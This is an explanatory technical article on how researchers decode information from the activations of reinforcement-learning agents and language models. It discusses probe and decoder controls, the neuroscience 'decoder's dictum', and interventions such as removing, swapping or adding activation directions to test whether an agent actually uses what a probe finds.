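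Powerful decoders are less likely to miss information. In a harder task, probes had to identify which word each word in a sentence is grammatically attached to. Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe reached 89.0% and one with two hidden layers reached 93.9%, so the simpler probe apparently couldn't access some of the information. The dinosaur game was a more extreme case, since only a deep probe could locate the cactus accurately.

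*High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) uses a diffusion model as its decoder, which turns random noise into an image step by step. Guided by 2,048 numbers from a network that encodes photographs, it produces realistic images very close to the original. With this kind of decoder, a researcher can generate many images from the same activations. If the lava moves between images, the activations don't determine its position. If it stays in place, its position may come from the activations, but it could also come from a rule the decoder learned, such as "lava lies beside the block".

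The researchers also passed the generated images back through the encoder and confirmed that the resulting codes matched the original ones. If an agent's layer ignored lava, this check would not detect lava drawn in the wrong place, because the lava's position would not affect the code.

The choice of decoder therefore depends on the claim. Showing that a layer has lost information about the lava requires a powerful decoder that fails to recover it, while showing that the information is easy to recover requires a simple decoder that succeeds on new levels with rearranged objects. Reporting results from both decoders also shows whether the difference in reconstruction between goals and hazards depends on the decoder.

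### Human preferences in an agent's activations

*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) is an early study that used several of these controls together. It trained agents to collect apples in a small grid world with a simulated human. If an agent took too many apples, the human became angry and started taking them back. The agent could scare the human away with an electric fence, but running the fence reduced its reward at every step, so the best strategy was to switch it on just before the human became angry.

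Wichers then trained classifiers on 50 labelled examples to predict whether the human's preferences were satisfied. Preferences were labelled unsatisfied if the human was angry or had been scared away by the fence. The scores below are AUCs, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
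|---|---|
| Activations of the agent's last hidden layer | 0.93 |
| The single most informative unit | 0.88 |
| Raw image | 0.80 |
| The agent's estimated return for each action | 0.79 |
| Activations of an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples | 0.79 |
| Code of an autoencoder | 0.60 |

Processing an image can't add information about it, so the activations probably scored higher because they made the answer easier to learn from 50 examples. With more labels, the classifier trained on the raw image might have scored as well.

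The agent without the penalty is the most useful control. It had no incentive to track the human's mood, and its activations were no better than the raw image for classifying that mood. Wichers also checked that the images from the two versions were about equally hard to classify (0.80 and 0.78). The penalty therefore probably caused the improvement.

The autoencoder's reconstructions were good enough to count the apples, yet its code was the worst input for predicting the human's mood. Balestriero and LeCun found a similar mismatch with photographs. The study did not reconstruct images from the agent's activations, so it can't show whether those reconstructions would have looked better or worse. The result also may not generalise, since a follow-up project found no such advantage in the first-person shooter *Doom*.

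### Autoencoders trained on an agent's frames

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* studies five agents by training an autoencoder on each agent's frames instead of probing its layers. Each agent played ten levels of CoinRun for a million steps, and some earned extra reward for curiosity. Two of the curious agents had the sharpest reconstructions, and a deep Q-network had the blurriest. The author interprets this as a difference in the agents' internal representations.

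The autoencoder never receives the agents' activations, so it would have learned the same code if a person had produced the same frames. Two agents with different networks would also get the same result, apart from chance differences in training, if they visited the same places. A single frozen agent could get different results if it played different sets of levels.

The author also measured how clearly the autoencoders' codes separated into clusters. On a scale from −1 to 1, the best curious agent scored 0.46 and the deep Q-network 0.28. These figures have the same limitation, since they measure how the autoencoder arranges the frames, though they may partly reflect how widely the agents explored. The deep Q-network's images may be blurry only because its autoencoder needed more training.

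Comparing the five agents' layers would require a reconstruction probe for each agent, with every agent processing the same frames. Untrained copies would be especially important because one agent used a transformer.

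## Testing whether the agent uses what the decoder recovers

To find out what information an agent uses, a researcher has to intervene and see whether the agent's actions change. Even if a reconstruction of the lava room passes every control, so that the lava's position does come from the agent's activations, the agent may choose its actions without using that information. An agent can also depend on information that no decoder turns into a recognisable picture.

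The easiest test is to change the observation. If replacing the lava with floor leaves the action probabilities the same, the agent isn't using the lava in that scene. If the probabilities change, some part of the network uses the lava, but not necessarily the layer that gave the sharp reconstruction, so testing a particular layer requires editing its activations.

### Recoverable but idle

Decoders recover less detail from the deeper layers of ordinary image classifiers, which led many researchers to believe that a network must discard irrelevant detail to classify well. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, showed that this is unnecessary. Their network splits its activations into two halves, a and b, and each block computes

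(a, b) → (b, a + F(b))

where F is a short series of convolutions. The output contains b, so one can compute F(b) and subtract it to get a back. If a is 3, b is 5 and F squares its input, the output is (5, 28), and 28 − 25 = 3. Squaring loses the sign of a number, but the block as a whole loses nothing. The network also rearranges pixels between blocks, which is reversible too.

One version misclassified 24.7% of photographs from 1,000 categories, the same as a standard network, but it had 181 million parameters and the standard network had 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters misclassified 26.7%. Both versions keep every detail of the photograph until the last stage, which averages over image positions and computes the class scores. With a perfect decoder, an agent built this way would have a goal–hazard difference of zero regardless of what it prioritised.

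Language models can also preserve their whole input, without any special design. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts almost surely produce different activations at the last position. For two texts s and s′, they consider the squared distance between the activations r as a function of the model's weights θ:

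f(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The components of these models are smooth enough to make f analytic, so a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two texts, so f is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same activations. Gradient descent can't map a region with volume into a set without any, so the result also holds after training.

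A comparison of about 5 billion pairs of texts in each of six models found no two texts with the same activations. The same study also recovered text exactly, using an algorithm that goes through the positions in order and tries possible tokens (words or parts of words) until one produces the observed activations. It recovered all 100 test texts, each 20 tokens long, from the activations of a small model, taking 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having only one correct answer, which is difficult to compute efficiently.

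The proof requires a finite set of possible inputs and smooth activation functions. It doesn't cover the many image-based agents whose networks set negative activations to zero, a step that can merge different inputs. It would cover an untrained transformer with smooth activation functions that receives the lava room as a sequence of cell types. Such a network preserves the whole room before any training, so finding the lava in its layers isn't evidence of what the agent prioritises. How easily a particular decoder extracts the lava could still differ.

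*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states as a formal proposition that a readout may decode a property even though changing that property never changes the network's output. For example, suppose a layer has two units, one holding the direction of the goal and the other holding the floor's colour, and the next layer gives the colour unit a weight of zero. A decoder can recover the colour perfectly, but repainting the floor never affects what the agent does.

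### Used but hard to redraw

As with the ideal actor in the corridor, an object can determine what an agent does and still be poorly reconstructed. Suppose the agent has to choose between a left and a right corridor of six cells each, and lava is equally likely to be in any one of the 12 cells. A late layer may keep only one unit that amounts to "do not go left". That layer then doesn't encode which of the six left cells contains the lava.

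Even the best decoder reaches a skill score of only 0.09 for the lava, which it draws as a faint smear along one corridor. But flipping that one unit would send the agent into the lava. The agent might also walk into it if it had to play from the reconstructed frames, even though its own layer holds all the information it needs to avoid the lava.

A decoder trained to predict which corridor contains the lava would be right every time, but the researcher would first have to guess that this is the property to look for.

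### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode what people see from their brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise a common inference that they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. By "represents" they mean that the pattern carries the information and plays a role in the system because it carries that information.

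The argument for the dictum assumes that the brain must be able to decode its own signals. Many neuroscientists think it does so by computing weighted sums of the activity of many neurons. A linear classifier also computes a weighted sum, so the rest of the brain should be able to extract whatever the classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reject this last step because a linear classifier will exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

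Most cells in the brain area MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex (V1) are sensitive to motion at all. But in one experiment, a classifier identified motion from brain scans with 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in MT+. The difference appears to come from a bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which has little to do with how either area encodes motion.

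Ritchie and colleagues cite influential studies and reviews that accept the dictum, in response to the claim that no careful scientist believes it. The motion example rules out another reply, which is to trust only the areas where decoding works best. Failing to decode information doesn't show that it is absent, either. In monkeys, decoding from brain scans failed to find the identity of faces in areas where recordings of single neurons showed that it was strongly represented.

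The strongest reply is that decoded information counts as represented if it predicts behaviour. In one study where people judged shapes, classifiers could decode the shape category from two parts of the visual cortex. Only one part showed better decoding when people answered correctly, which suggests that only this part drove the answers. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as useful evidence but not proof, because an area can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. They prefer tests in which the arrangement of the activity predicts behaviour in detail. For example, people respond faster to pictures that evoke brain activity further from a classifier's boundary between two categories. An equivalent test for an agent would check whether it avoids a cell more strongly when the agent's activations lie further on the "lava" side of a probe's boundary.

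The debate is partly about what "representation" means. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) holds that decoding shows only that information is present, and that calling it a representation adds the claim that other brain regions read it out. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a weaker sense, in which the information only has to be in a usable format, which a linear decoder can test. What counts as usable depends on what reads the information, so with a complicated enough decoder, even the retina would count as representing which object a person is looking at.

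A successful decoder doesn't show what format the information is stored in. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features, which was possible because the two map systematically onto each other. Similarly, a decoder that draws lava on a map doesn't show that the agent stores a map.

Researchers who study artificial agents have the advantage of knowing exactly what the next layer computes. If that layer receives only the activations h and multiplies them by a weight matrix W, then adding any multiple of a direction d to h doesn't change the layer's output when Wd = 0. For example, if W has the single row (1, −1), adding the same amount to both units changes nothing. A probe could still decode information from the sum of the two units, but the layer wouldn't use that information. In real networks,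 Wd is rarely exactly zero and later layers are not linear, so researchers usually measure the effect by experiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the decoded information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

### Removing, swapping and adding information

Suppose the agent stands at a junction where the left and right routes to the goal are equally long. It turns left with probability 0.50 when there is no lava, and 0.02 when there is lava in the first cell on the left. A linear probe detects this lava from a hidden layer, and d is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1.

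To remove the information, the researcher sets the activations' component along d to m, its average in scenes without lava:

h′ = h − (h·d − m)d

For example, if a layer has two units, with d = (0.6, 0.8), h = (3, 1) and m = 1, the component h·d is 2.6, so the edit subtracts 1.6d, or (0.96, 1.28), and leaves (2.04, −0.28). The rest of the network then runs as usual. If the probability of turning left rises from 0.02 to 0.38, the edit has produced (0.38 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or 75%, of the effect of removing the lava from the scene.

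If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, the agent may not use the lava information in this layer, or the layer may hold a second copy. Training a new probe on the edited activations tests for a second copy. If the new probe still finds the lava, the researcher can remove its direction too and repeat until no probe succeeds, although each removal also deletes more of the layer's other information.

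Swapping uses two scenes that differ only in the lava. The agent runs on scene A, which has lava, but some of its activations come from scene B, which has none. Swapping a whole layer is uninformative if all later computation depends on that layer, because the agent will then behave exactly as it does in scene B. The researcher should therefore swap only the units or directions that are supposed to carry the lava:

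h′ = h_A + ((h_B − h_A)·d)d

A useful check is to swap the same units between scenes with the lava in the same place but different walls or floor colours. If those units carry only the lava's position, the swap should have no effect.

In a room without lava, the researcher can instead add αd to the activations, where α is the usual difference along d between scenes with and without lava. If the agent uses this direction, it should turn left less often. This is a demanding test because the edit has to produce a specific new behaviour, whereas removing d could make the agent stop avoiding lava just by damaging the network.

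A decoder with several layers has no single direction for lava. The researcher can instead search for a small change in the activations that moves the lava in the decoded picture. However, the search may find a change that affects only the decoder. Swapping activations between scenes avoids this problem because all the values come from real scenes.

To compare goals with hazards, the researcher would apply the same edits to both and measure each effect in scenes where the edited object should affect the agent's choice. Removing lava information may have no effect when the lava is far away, even if the agent depends on it completely when the lava is in the next cell. The results could also fail to match the goal–hazard difference, as the example of the two corridors suggests.

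### Side effects and random directions

An edit usually changes more than the feature it targets. If lava tends to lie near walls in the probe's training data, the lava direction will partly encode walls, and removing it may make the agent bump into them. A large edit can also produce activations that the network never encountered in training, and the agent may then change course only because its later layers no longer work properly. Checking that the edited agent still finds its way in rooms where lava is irrelevant helps detect both problems.

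The standard control is to make edits of the same size in many random directions, because a single one may have an unusual effect by chance. If these edits change the agent's actions just as much, the effect is not specific to lava.

Random directions are a fairly weak control. In a layer with 256 units, the overlap between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/√256, or 1/16, so a random edit of length 8 moves the activations only about 0.5 along the lava direction. It will also mostly miss the few directions that matter most to the next layer. A stricter control uses a direction that decodes something else, such as floor colour, and varies about as much as the lava direction in normal play.

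Testing a specific prediction, such as "the agent will now go right", is more informative than measuring a drop in score, which shows only that the edit did some damage. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* injected a probe's direction for a dish into an agent that cooks with a partner, and the team's score dropped by 20 points. The layer was a flat list of 64 numbers with no link to places in the kitchen, so it was impossible to tell what the agent had taken the dish to be doing or where.

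### Redirecting a maze agent

In 2023, researchers made an influential set of edits to an agent that finds cheese in mazes. The agent had 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and it saw the whole maze as a 64 × 64 pixel image. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

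The researchers studied a layer halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations each. By looking at the activations while moving the cheese around, they found 11 channels that tracked its position. These channels were already rough maps of where the cheese was, so the researchers did not need a decoder.

The researchers recorded the layer's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference. They then subtracted this difference from the layer's activations at every step as the agent moved through the maze. At the fork where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner, the median probability of taking the path to the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. Random changes of similar size instead made the agent's movements incoherent.

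Adding the difference instead of subtracting it did almost nothing, so the difference did not represent a general desire for cheese that could be turned up or down. Subtracting it worked in another maze only if the cheese was in about the same place. The researchers suggest that subtracting it hides the cheese from the rest of the network, while adding it has little effect because the agent can already see the cheese. If so, the edit changed what the agent perceived and not how much it valued cheese.

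Changing a single activation could also redirect the agent. In one of the 11 channels, the activation at the cheese's position is normally about 0.6. Setting an activation elsewhere in that channel to about 5.5 often made the agent go to the corresponding place in the maze. This worked reliably in the upper right of the maze and less well elsewhere. The test shows that the channel can steer the agent, but because 5.5 is about nine times the normal value, it doesn't show how much the agent normally relies on the channel.

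In a swapping test, the researchers replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze, which kept all activations within their normal range. They then did the same with 11 randomly chosen channels. The table shows the average change in action probabilities across 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place in both mazes | Cheese in different places |
|---|---|---|
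| The 11 that track cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese in the other maze mattered only for the channels that track it, as expected. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing those channels had a larger effect than replacing the others, so they may also carry other information. The effects were weaker than the researchers had hoped, but they were averaged over every position in a maze, which can hide a large change at the one fork where the agent has to choose.

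Later research on a related game shows that an edit can cleanly change an agent's behaviour without targeting information about a particular object. The agent had learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order. In a test maze where it could reach any of them directly, it took the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key 94% of the time, and it could still navigate. Activations in this network rise as the agent collects keys, so the edit may have produced activations like those from later in the game.

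### Probes that failed to steer

In the maze agent, researchers found channels that already looked like maps. A 2025 project tried to steer a different agent using directions found by linear probes. This agent was a transformer with about five million parameters that played Craftax, a survival game with many tasks. The probes predicted what it would do next, such as which item it would gather or craft and which square it would interact with, but the attempt to steer it failed.

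The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, since the agent's surroundings and the items it carries often make it obvious what it will do next. The probes' accuracy is therefore not evidence that the agent had worked out a goal internally. Adding the probes' directions to the activations also failed to make the agent pursue other goals. The agent may still have internal goals, because the probes were linear and covered only four guesses about what they might be.

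Changing the agent's weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as rewards for hunting cows or placing stone on lava, then transferred to the original agent the weights that had changed most. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make the original do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. But those weights had just been trained on the new reward, so the result doesn't show that the original agent used any information a probe had recovered. The researchers interpret the weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, not as a general planner that could pursue any goal.

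*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* reports a clearer contrast between decoding and steering. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid, have to reach separate goals through three narrow corridors, and are penalised for colliding. Each agent knows its own goal but has to infer its partner's from how the partner moves. A linear probe on one agent's recurrent state predicted which corridor the partner would take. Its F1 score was 0.344 at the start, about chance, and 0.903 by the fifth step.

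The author then took the probe's direction for a different corridor, scaled it to match the size of the recurrent state, and added it to that state during an episode. The agent's action probabilities shifted slightly at that moment, but its route did not change. Among the three corridors' directions, only the right-hand one produced a larger shift than a random direction, and that shift was just 1.35 times as large.

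The author's explanation is that the policy does not depend on the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor. The state passes through non-linear steps before it affects the action, and the information may be spread thinly over its 2,016 numbers. Another possible explanation is that the agent can still see its partner, so the next observation may correct the false information. The partner's position may also reveal its corridor by the fifth step, so the probe could succeed without the agent having inferred anything. A probe trained on the recent observations would test this. The author adds that both agents share weights, so the decoded intent could be a by-product of the agent's knowledge of how it would behave itself.

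### Measuring reward and encoded state separately

An agent that walks into lava may have failed to encode it, or may have encoded it and chosen badly. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) presents tasks that can be used to distinguish these failures. Each task is a small machine that moves between hidden states as symbols arrive. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability one half; otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state.

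Because the machine is known, Allchin can calculate the best possible success rate. If V(q, r) is the chance of success from state q with r steps left, then

V(q, r) = ½ maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + ½ meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

where δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a. In one task, the agent succeeds if the number of 1s is even at the end. With one step left, it always succeeds if it controls the last symbol and succeeds half the time if it doesn't, so the best possible rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 67% of the best rate.

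A linear probe then tests whether the agent's activations encode the hidden state. Allchin calls it a perception gap when the network could have encoded the state but the probe can't recover it from the trained agent, and a planning gap when the probe recovers the state but the agent still earns little reward. One agent had to make the sequence end in 1000. The probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common state, but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward. On another task, based on barcode check digits, the probe was only 3 points more accurate than this baseline, and the agent earned 18%. The rewards alone would not have shown that only the first agent encoded the state.

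The reverse case, in which an agent earns high reward without encoding the state, was rare. Allchin found 106 perception gaps on 153 randomly generated machines, and the agent earned at least 85% of the best reward in only two of them. To check whether the probe was penalising agents for merging states they don't need to distinguish, Allchin treated states as the same if they always had the same value and the same best actions. None of the classifications changed.

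To test whether the agent uses the decoded state, Allchin shifted the activations in the direction of a different state and counted how often the agent switched to the action that the machine's rules predicted. As a control, Allchin shifted the activations by the same amount in random directions.

| Agents | Decoded direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained on reward alone, sequence must end in 101 | 0.04–0.47 | 0.04–0.07 |
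| Seven also trained to predict the hidden state | 0.32–0.68 | 0.00–0.21 |

Of the five agents trained on reward alone, three responded to the edit and two responded no more than they did to an edit along a random direction. The agents had the same design and task, and differed only in their random starting conditions and experience. Whether an agent uses the information can therefore vary between training runs, so a result from one agent may not hold for another. Allchin does not conclude that the other two agents ignored the state, since their policies could depend on it along a direction that the probe did not find.

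Allchin also trained small language models on similar tasks. In one run, the model's performance fell to 6% of the best possible reward, below the 18% for random play. A linear probe still identified the hidden state with a class-balanced accuracy of 78%, where chance was at most 20%. The same probe method had reached 87% before any training on the task, so the information did not originate from training on reward.
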